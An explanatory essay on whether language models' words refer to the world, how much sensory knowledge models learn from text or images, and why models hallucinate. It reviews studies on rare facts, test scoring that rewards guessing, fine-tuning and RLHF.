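Luke's sentence that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete is false because "Peano" refers to Peano, but the proof was Kurt Gödel's. In the same way, a model's statement that Craig Smith won certain awards is false only if "Craig Smith" refers to Craig Smith. If the model's words referred to nothing, they would be neither true nor false until a reader took them to be about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and say that a model can sometimes hallucinate and still have states that are about the world.

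One of their thought experiments suggests that reference wouldn't even make hallucination rarer. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. By their theory, only the trained model's states refer to things, because the untrained model has no history of selection. But the same weights give the same probabilities for every token, so both models would invent awards for Smith equally often. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding, and on this account they could. Cojocariu, from the other side, also holds that no test of what a system writes could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.

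A model whose words refer to things in the world could therefore still make things up. A camera, a body or a well-informed rater might reduce its false statements, but they would do so by giving it better information or an incentive to use the information it already has.

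## What do models trained on text know about the sensory world?

Ilya Sutskever argued that a network could learn from text alone how colours resemble one another. People blind from birth are the closest human test of this, because they learn about colour mostly from what other people say. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, they associate colours with things consistently. They agree with sighted people more about natural things, such as bananas, and objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about other manufactured objects. A likely reason is that people often mention yellow bananas and red stop signs but have little reason to mention the colour of a stapler.

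The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that blind people's conceptual knowledge strongly resembles sighted people's, even for things people usually learn about by sight. Colour blindness provides weaker evidence, because men with red-green colour blindness can see some colours and so don't rely on language alone. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 such men and 66 other men to link 12 colours with 20 emotions. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 when the colours appeared as words and 0.80 when they appeared as patches.

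Blind people learn by touch as well as from language, so a model trained only on text gives a clearer test of what can be learned about the sensory world from language alone.

### How much do you experience a flower by smelling it?

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rate about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two large existing surveys, and the models rated the words under the same instructions. Seven scales covered general properties, such as how pleasant a word is and how easily it brings an image to mind. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or legs.

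*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, covered two OpenAI models. The figures below are rank correlations, which are 1 if the model and the people ranked the words in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General scales (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
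| How easily the word brings an image to mind | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The final version added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. All four models again matched people best on the general scales. The OpenAI models did worst on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The model's agreement was not detectably lower in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, but this was true of only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. Those six results on the senses and movement all came from GPT-4.

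They suggest two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, better use of text could narrow the gap.

A Chinese study suggests that text contains a good deal of this information. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on the same eleven sensory and movement scales, then used simple regressions to predict them from lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. The new ratings matched an earlier Chinese set about equally well on the words they shared. Unlike Xu's models, however, the regressions were trained on examples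 of human ratings.

Newer models give ratings closer to people's. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between one group of people and another, and larger models generally did better. But the scales included morality and time as well as colour and touch, so a model could have a good average but do poorly on the sensory scales. Two small Gemma 3 models, which Chlapanis and colleagues examined more closely, still fell far short of people on those scales.

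### Did pictures make GPT-4 better?

GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 had only trained on text. To see whether this explained the improvement, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each scale followed the sight scale in people's ratings. GPT-4 had improved most on the scales closest to sight, and this closeness accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across scales. When they compared Gemini, which had also trained on images, with the text-only PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. In the earlier version, the pattern for GPT-4 weakened when they replaced sight with another scale as the reference.

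This is suggestive, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI had not disclosed, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3.5 already ranked words by pleasantness almost as people do but did badly on sight and imagery, so any general improvement would have had the most room to show up on the visual scales.

A later result makes the explanation less convincing. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that also accepts images, and it scored −0.08 on the sight scale. They asked about one word at a time, whereas Xu's team used lists, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But a model can evidently learn to process images and still give poor ratings for sight.

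A better test compares a language model with a version of the same model trained further on images. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), the text-only Qwen2.5 rated how concrete words are with a typical error of 0.75 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.98 for its image-trained counterpart. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two pairs of Qwen3 models on their 14 scales, and the text-only model did better in both pairs. In the larger pair, the text-only model scored 0.70 and the image-trained one 0.52, though the paired models may also have differed in other training.

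Jiang and colleagues also showed the models a picture with each word. With pictures from one large collection, the image-trained Qwen2.5's error on concrete words fell from 1.14 to 0.82, but its error on abstract words rose from 0.77 to 1.07. The pictures tended to raise ratings, as if a photograph retrieved for an abstract word were evidence that the word named something visible. When fifty people rated words for imagery with the same kind of pictures, their ratings didn't get worse to a comparable degree.

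Image training of this kind therefore doesn't reliably improve a model's sensory ratings. The open models in these pairs trained on language first and images later, whereas GPT-4 and Gemini reportedly had images in pretraining. Images might help more if they are included early in training.

### Can people's ratings stand in for senses?

Wu and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's ratings without pictures. They used supervised fine-tuning on human ratings of 2,358 English words on all eleven sensory and movement scales, a total of 25,938 examples, and then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

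The main measure compares the overall structure of the model's ratings with that of people's. Each word has eleven ratings, which can be used to calculate how different any two words are. If people rate "drum" much like "trumpet" and very unlike "soup", a good model's ratings should show the same pattern. The correlation between the model's differences and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English words and their ratings. The Dutch ratings covered only the six senses, but they also improved the match on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Even with training in English, taste improved less than most scales, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the human taste ratings, which are close to zero for most words and give the model little to learn from.

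Wu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge. It did no better than the original on five of the eleven rating scales and only slightly better on the rest. They conclude that the form of the training task matters. But this copy had only 800 questions, while the other copies had at least 14,000 ratings, so it may just have had too little training.

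It's less clear what changed inside the model. Wu and colleagues infer that training reorganised its representations, because the words it rated most accurately changed after training. But they measured only the model's answers, not its hidden states, so it may instead have learned to turn what it already represented into numbers from 0 to 5. Chlapanis and colleagues found signs of information that the two Gemma models didn't use in their ratings. Some internal features followed human ratings more closely than the models' own ratings did.

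Ratings carry more information than preferences. A whole number from 0 to 5 carries up to 2.6 bits, whereas a choice between two answers carries at most one. At 2.6 bits each, the 25,938 English examples contain at most about 67,000 bits, or as much as 27 pages of text. A rating also shows the model what its answer should have been. If people rate "thunder" 5 for hearing and the model answers 1, it learns that the right answer was 5. If a rater instead prefers an answer of 2 to an answer of 1, the model learns only that 2 is better, though both are far too low.

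But a rating is still a report of someone else's experience. Ratings can teach a model that people experience thunder mainly by hearing it, and people's reports are the right evidence for that because it is a fact about people. A rating of how much people use their hands with a cup doesn't indicate how hard to grip a wet one, which someone holding the cup would feel as it slipped. Fine-tuning on ratings therefore reproduces some of what people say about their senses, but it does not replace sensing.

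### What does training on pictures change?

Learning from pictures might improve something that word ratings don't measure. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions that were further trained on images, using only text to test them. A model might read that there was a dog on a yellow surfboard and have to say whether the scene contained any mammals. To score a point, it also had to correctly answer four questions about categories that dogs don't belong to, such as fruit.

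The image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs. But when the models were asked direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The two models in each pair also arranged categories internally in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training hardly changed the models' knowledge of categories but helped them use it.

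Qin and colleagues compared the internal states of one pair of models, one trained with images and the other on text alone. When reading a question, the image-trained model distinguished correct categories from wrong ones more clearly in its internal state. It also tended to be more accurate when members of a category looked alike, as horses and other equines do, which suggests that the pictures helped. But image training usually includes a lot of practice at answering questions about scenes, which could also explain part of the gain. Qin and colleagues ruled out memorised answers as an explanation, because most of the image-trained models did little better than chance without the descriptions.

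The benefit disappeared in a task closer to visualising. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models code that would draw rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in shuffled order, and asked how many there were of each. The image-trained models did much better when shown the finished picture. Given only the code, they did no better than their text-only counterparts, and probes detected no more visual structure in their hidden states.

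Singh and colleagues then used distillation to train one model to visualise. A teacher copy received the picture while a student copy received the code, and training pushed the student's hidden states towards the teacher's. Neither copy's input mentioned counting. The student usually counted better than the original models, even with up to eight shapes, though it had trained on no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the study tested only this one artificial task. Still, the result suggests that ordinary image training had left useful visual information out of the model's processing of text, and that more direct training can add some of it.

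Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, reversed the usual order by using pictures before text. A new language model normally starts with random numbers for each word, but she gave words such as "banana" starting values computed from images of the things they name. She then trained the model only on text, using about ten million words, roughly what a child hears.

The pictures made no consistent difference on tests of grammar, but the model did slightly better on the properties of objects. In one test, models had to pick the more plausible of two sentences, such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". Models with visual starting values scored two to three percentage points higher than ordinary ones in all three repetitions, and the gain was largest for colour. Sutskever had said that a network would learn colours faster from pictures, and the advantage did appear early in training.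 It also lasted to the end, but the models were trained on only ten million words. Large models are trained on trillions, and more text might have removed the advantage.

Most of the words with visual starting values were also common ones. After Bylinina adjusted for how often the words appeared, pairs of nouns with visual starting values gained 1.2 points and the others gained 1.0. The pictures may have helped the whole model a little, but she couldn't trace the gain to the words that had them. She then used computer-generated pictures to give another 1,155 words visual starting values, but this added nothing. That result is weak evidence either way, because many of the words shared the same generated scenes and ended up with nearly identical values.

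### What comes to mind for "justice"

People connect abstract words with experience, even though no single picture shows what such a word means. For "art", someone might think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis and colleagues had models list four things associated with each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social life, and verbal associations.

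Feelings and internal states made up 32.5 per cent of the human answers, and verbal associations made up 26 per cent. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two leading models of early 2026, feelings and internal states made up only 13.5 per cent, while verbal associations made up 45 and 48 per cent. The models also differed from people in which words they linked to each kind of experience. No model's pattern across the words correlated with the human pattern above 0.38, whereas the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. The human answers came from a German study, so translation could account for some of the gap, but a second experiment with different words and participants gave almost the same result.

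The same models had done much better when rating words on scales that named the kind of experience. They can evidently judge how strongly people connect a word with emotion, but they don't mention emotion as people do. Asking them to recall personal experiences made the match worse. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of improved it for two of the three models tested, but only to 0.34 at best.

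Some of the difference may come from training after pretraining. In two pairs of small models, the version with only pretraining was closer to people (0.45 versus 0.36, and 0.41 versus 0.37). The comparison is rough because these models couldn't do the task without three worked examples, and the choice of examples could shift their answers. The versions with only pretraining still relied too much on verbal associations.

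A model can be accurate without free-associating like a person. If someone asks what justice is, a definition may be more useful than a memory of feeling cheated. The experiment mainly shows that a good score on ratings doesn't establish that a model will use the same knowledge in other tasks.

### Bananas in general and the banana on the table

Text and human labels are good sources of facts about kinds of things and how people usually react to them. A model can learn from them that bananas are yellow, that people hear thunder and that funerals are sad. Text and labels are weaker sources of information about taste, smell and movement. More human ratings would probably help with these, especially for words that people rate well above zero.

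The tests above mostly cover things in general, so even a perfect score would not show that a model knows the condition of a particular object. Someone blind from birth may know that bananas are yellow and turn brown, but still has to feel, smell or ask about the one on the table to find out whether it has gone off. A language model needs to be given a description, a picture or other sensor data. A picture would show the brown patches, but finding out how soft the banana is underneath requires pressing it.

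## Why do language models hallucinate, and which causes can feedback reach?

People ask language models many questions that nobody could answer by looking or touching. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

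The model had not learned the person's birthday but gave a date anyway. Feedback can teach a model to stop guessing without teaching it the missing fact, so we should consider the causes of hallucination separately.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model would invent birthdays even if its training text contained no mistakes. They distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, which don't. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it. But no rule determines that the novel *The Shining* came out in 1977, so a model has to learn the date from repeated mentions (example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, 2026).

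The proof uses a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, 20 of them from species seen only once. The method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. If every species had turned up many times, the estimate would be close to zero.

The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays stated in the training text appear there only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A model that predicts text well will therefore give about a fifth of its probability for birthdays to ones it has never read. It has no way to infer each person's date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. When the model writes text, about a fifth of the birthdays it states will be made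 up, and nearly all of those will be false.

This applies to a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could reduce its loss by rescaling them.

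The 2025 paper extended the proof to models that respond to prompts and can abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". It also connected generating statements to a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on a classification test with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. For birthdays that the model has never read, a classifier can do little better than guess, so its error rate is near one half and nearly all of the model's own statements about them will be false.

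For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99 per cent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 0.2 and N is a billion, the two middle terms are about 0.005 each, so the error rate is at least 0.19 − δ. With only a million examples, the third term would be 0.12, and the lower bound would be much smaller.

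A model can escape the bound if its calibration error, δ, is large. One that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text terribly. Hallucinations are therefore not inevitable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out. The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained, and later training can trade calibration for fewer false statements.

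Experiments support the general relationship but not exact predictions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied considerably with the model and the data. The original proof also defines truth in an odd way. As *Innovation* (2026) makes explicit, the proof counts as fact whatever the source of the training text contains. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something Wikipedia leaves out, even if the statement is true.

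Rare facts can't be the whole explanation either. Books and academic papers are usually mentioned many times, in catalogues, on personal web pages and in other people's references, so the bound gives little reason to expect models to invent references. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn.

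Preferences are a very inefficient way to supply missing facts. Picking out a person's birthday from 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, and a comparison between two answers provides at most one bit. A model would therefore need at least nine comparisons per person, from raters who already knew the birthday. Learning to abstain is easier because one habit applies to millions of missing facts.

### Scores that reward guessing

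Models do not always learn that habit, and the scoring of tests may be one reason. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the calculation for a model that is 30 per cent sure of its answer.

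| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

When a test scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, even a wild guess is worth making. Most tests of language models are scored this way. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only a little.

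The final version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy because it had slightly more right answers.

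They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025: each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, but its score with a one-point penalty for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Those figures imply that its wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per cent of questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected the remedy.

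When the questions included the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look bad. It doesn't show that such scores made the models guess in the first place, because leaderboard scores affect training only indirectly, through the data and methods that developers choose. A verifiable reward of one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise has the same flaw, and training uses it to adjust the model's weights. If some of a model's attempts at a question are lucky guesses, GRPO reinforces them, and it treats an honest "I don't know" exactly like a wrong answer.

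Kalai and colleagues write that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks". Someone who makes up a friend's birthday soon learns from the embarrassment, not from anything they sense about the date. Penalizing wrong answers in the score can teach a model the same lesson, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one way to train models with confidence thresholds. Choosing the penalty is harder, because a made-up meaning for an acronym may do no harm while a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, and users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

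### Copying answers the model could not know

Supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to guess, even though it doesn't score the model's answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk reported by the news site The Decoder. Suppose the training examples include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "science fiction". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to give answers it has already learned. Suppose another example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", and that fact was not in the pretraining data. The answer is correct, but the model can't distinguish it from a guess, so it learns to give a name confidently when it has no information.

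The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Using a stronger model to write them doesn't help, since it will also include facts the weaker model lacks. Conversely, if an example answers "I don't know" to a question the model can answer, the model learns to withhold information.

Later experiments support the prediction, though not every part of the explanation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied how many of the example answers contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge, and its hallucinations increased roughly in proportion to the number of new-fact examples it learned. Stopping the training early would therefore prevent some of the hallucinations.

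Kang and colleagues tested what a model learns from such examples in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). When a fine-tuned model was asked a question outside its knowledge, its answer tended to resemble the answers in the unfamiliar training examples. If those answers were specific names, the model would produce specific names, but it could learn to say "I don't know" if that was the answer in the examples. This is close to what Schulman had predicted.

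*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for another possible mechanism, in which a model that has learned a new fact becomes more likely to give that answer even where it is irrelevant. A model that has just learned that one film is called "Solo" might give the same title for a different film. Here the model overuses a particular answer, whereas in Schulman's account it acquires a general tendency to make things up. Both could happen at once. The paper notes that the earlier tests mostly used short questions and mixed different types of knowledge, so they can't show how much each contributes to errors in longer writing.

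Developers can reduce hallucination by asking the model each training question several times before they train it, and changing the example's answer to "I don't know" where the model keeps getting it wrong. Schulman thought imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that it would need reinforcement learning to learn when to express it. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own attempts, so it gives information about what that model knows. Preferences give less of this information because they show only which answer a rater liked better, and the rater may not have the facts to judge either answer.

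### Knowing a fact and not using it

In February 2026 a question about washing a car became popular as a test of chatbots. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it began with a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. One sample answer in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) recommended driving only for someone who has difficulty walking.

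These models had presumably learned that a car wash needs a car. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the question to illustrate a different cause of error, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but follows a stronger association, such as the one between short distances and walking. The paper's test, TrapQA, has two parts.

One part contains 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option breaks a condition stated or implied in the question. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency gives a refund only for the original receipt. Asked what to submit to payroll, a model chose the original instead of a copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 3.6 per cent of the choices wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4 per cent. For 211 of the 500 choices, at least one of the four models was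 wrong. The models date from around the start of 2026 and the questions were designed to catch them out, so these figures don't indicate how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

The other part gives better evidence that the models had the knowledge. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, which physicist gave a certain lecture and belonged to the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Edward Witten or Albert Einstein? Hu and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, whether each man had won the prize.

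With little time to reason, Claude chose the wrong scientist on 23.9 per cent of questions. In 61 per cent of those failures, it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, its error rate fell to 0.17 per cent. Without the profiles, longer reasoning reduced the rate to 6.2 per cent. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.2 much less, and Gemini did slightly worse with it, though Gemini had helped to write the questions.

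Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often associations appear in pretraining text. Their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is a large part of what they want to explain. They also couldn't inspect the training data. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so that scientist's fame doesn't explain the errors. If frequency is responsible, it must be the frequency of more specific links, such as the one between a person and an award.

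*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests the car-wash question more directly, with the distance set at 100 metres. Six of the seven models favoured walking however the question was phrased. Removing or neutralising the distance moved all seven towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. As the distance increased, the preference for walking fell in almost the same pattern as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash lowered that preference somewhat at every distance, so the goal had some influence, but only as one factor weighed against the short distance, when it should have decided the answer.

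"You should walk" is bad advice more than a false statement of fact, so one could call it a failure of reasoning rather than a hallucination. Naming Einstein as the physicist who never won a Nobel Prize is a plain factual error. In both cases the model needs practice at using what it has already learned. Checked answers could supply that practice, and so could physical experience, since a robot that walked to the car wash would find that it had no car to wash.

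### Treating one's own words as evidence

A model's own outputs can also mislead it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with an example. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of many such experts, but the records don't include what the experts were told.

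As a spectator, the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. If the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it imitates the experts' overall behaviour and picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice as it treated theirs, it will conclude by the same calculation that the prize is certainly in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. If the experts had been right only nine times in ten, the model would be 90 per cent sure, which is still far too confident.

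The expert's choice was evidence because it depended on where the prize was. Since the model's choice didn't, the model should leave the probability at one half. Similarly, a barometer's reading is evidence about the weather, but not if you push the needle down by hand. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

If the model opens the box and finds a frog, it can learn from this effect and infer that the prize is in the other box. Training on the results of many such choices would also correct its overconfidence. About half of the boxes that the model picks will contain frogs. If it predicts a prize with 99 per cent confidence each time, its average loss will be about 2.31, compared with 0.69 at 50 per cent, so training lowers its confidence to 50 per cent. Training on more records of experts would never correct the overconfidence,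 because the experts always find the prize.

Much pretraining text comes from people who knew their subject. Someone who writes "Craig Smith won a" usually knows which award comes next, but a language model may pick "Pulitzer" from several plausible words. Because that word normally came from an informed writer in the training text, the model can then become more likely to add a year and a prize-winning story. Schulman likewise listed continuing an earlier mistake as one form of hallucination.

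Ortega and colleagues compare their solution to the efference copy, the brain's own record of its motor commands. A language model receives its own words in the same stream as everyone else's. In a chat, markers show which side wrote each message, but the model still has to learn that its own statements are weaker evidence than a document or a user's first-hand report. The paper shows that this error can occur but doesn't measure how many real hallucinations it causes. The problem shrinks when the prompt contains the information the model would otherwise lack. If a note on the table gives the prize's location, the model's choice depends on the note, and the model doesn't need to infer the location from its own choice.

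### Which feedback reaches which cause

| Cause | People's preferences | Answers checked against facts | Perception and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare or missing in the training text | Can encourage abstention, but rarely supply the fact | Can encourage abstention; supplying the fact usually takes a record | Can supply it only if the learner can sense it |
| Scores give nothing for abstaining | Can help if raters prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident guess | Can help if an error costs more than abstaining | Can help if a wrong guess has a cost |
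| Example answers go beyond what the model knows | Can help a little, because raters don't know where the model's knowledge ends | Can help by showing which questions the model gets wrong | Can help only with facts it can test by acting |
| The model knows the fact but doesn't use it | Can help where raters notice the slip | Can help with the kinds of question checked | Can help with physical conditions, such as needing the car |
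| The model treats its own words as evidence | Can help only if raters check the claims | Can help by showing how often its claims are right | Can help by showing what its action led to |

The entries for preferences and checked answers overlap because a rater who looks up every answer is also checking it against the facts. Perception and action have the clearest advantage where mistakes quickly produce visible results, as when someone opens a box expecting something else and finds a frog.

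A body can learn almost nothing about birthdays directly through its senses. A robot that met Adam Kalai could see his face, hear his voice and perhaps estimate his age, but it couldn't tell from these which day he was born. It might see a cake with candles, but that would be evidence from a human custom, and people often hold the party on the nearest weekend. Although people are present at their own birth, they know the date because their parents told them or because they read it on a certificate.

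A language model can also search the web for records. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, it still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. Some birthdays aren't public, and in those cases the model can only ask the person or say that it doesn't know.

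## Does training on human preferences reduce hallucination?

Raters who prefer an honest "I don't know" to an invented birthday can teach a model to stop inventing birthdays. But raters don't always prefer the honest answer, or know enough to recognize the invented one, so only measurement can show how RLHF affects hallucination. OpenAI published the first large set of measurements in 2022, with InstructGPT.

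### What RLHF added to InstructGPT

InstructGPT started as GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. OpenAI fine-tuned it on example answers and then applied RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3, in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. This comparison covers both stages of training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF. The charts in OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), separate the two stages. Their figures combine models of three sizes and put InstructGPT's rate slightly lower than the paper does.

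| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for all of the reduction in made-up content, meaning content that departs from a given source, and RLHF reversed some of that reduction. TruthfulQA tests for false statements about the world, using 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Supervised fine-tuning did not improve the TruthfulQA score, while RLHF doubled it. RLHF therefore made departures from a source more common and false statements about the world less common.

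After supervised fine-tuning, 51.5 per cent of the largest model's answers to TruthfulQA were true, but only 27.1 per cent were both true and informative. The other true answers were uninformative, like "I have no comment". After RLHF, 71.2 per cent of its answers were true and 68.9 per cent were both true and informative. RLHF did not improve the smallest model's results on the same test.

The raters' instructions may explain the rise in made-up content. OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness while it was collecting training data, and reversed those priorities only for the final evaluation. A summary with an extra, plausible detail can look more helpful. The model with only supervised fine-tuning may also have written shorter answers, which leave less room for made-up details.

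When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added that no hard evidence supports any of the theories. It also did not predict what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball when asked. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility. The reward model had apparently learned to give higher scores to humble phrasing whether or not the answer was uncertain.

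### What happened to the models' confidence

OpenAI's next large model showed a similar mixture of gains and losses. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF and much better afterwards. But its calibration got worse. Researchers usually measure this by sorting a model's answers into groups by confidence and calculating

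calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in half its answers and gets 80 per cent of those right. It is 60 per cent confident in the other half and gets 60 per cent of those right. Its calibration error is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0, or 0.05. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it.

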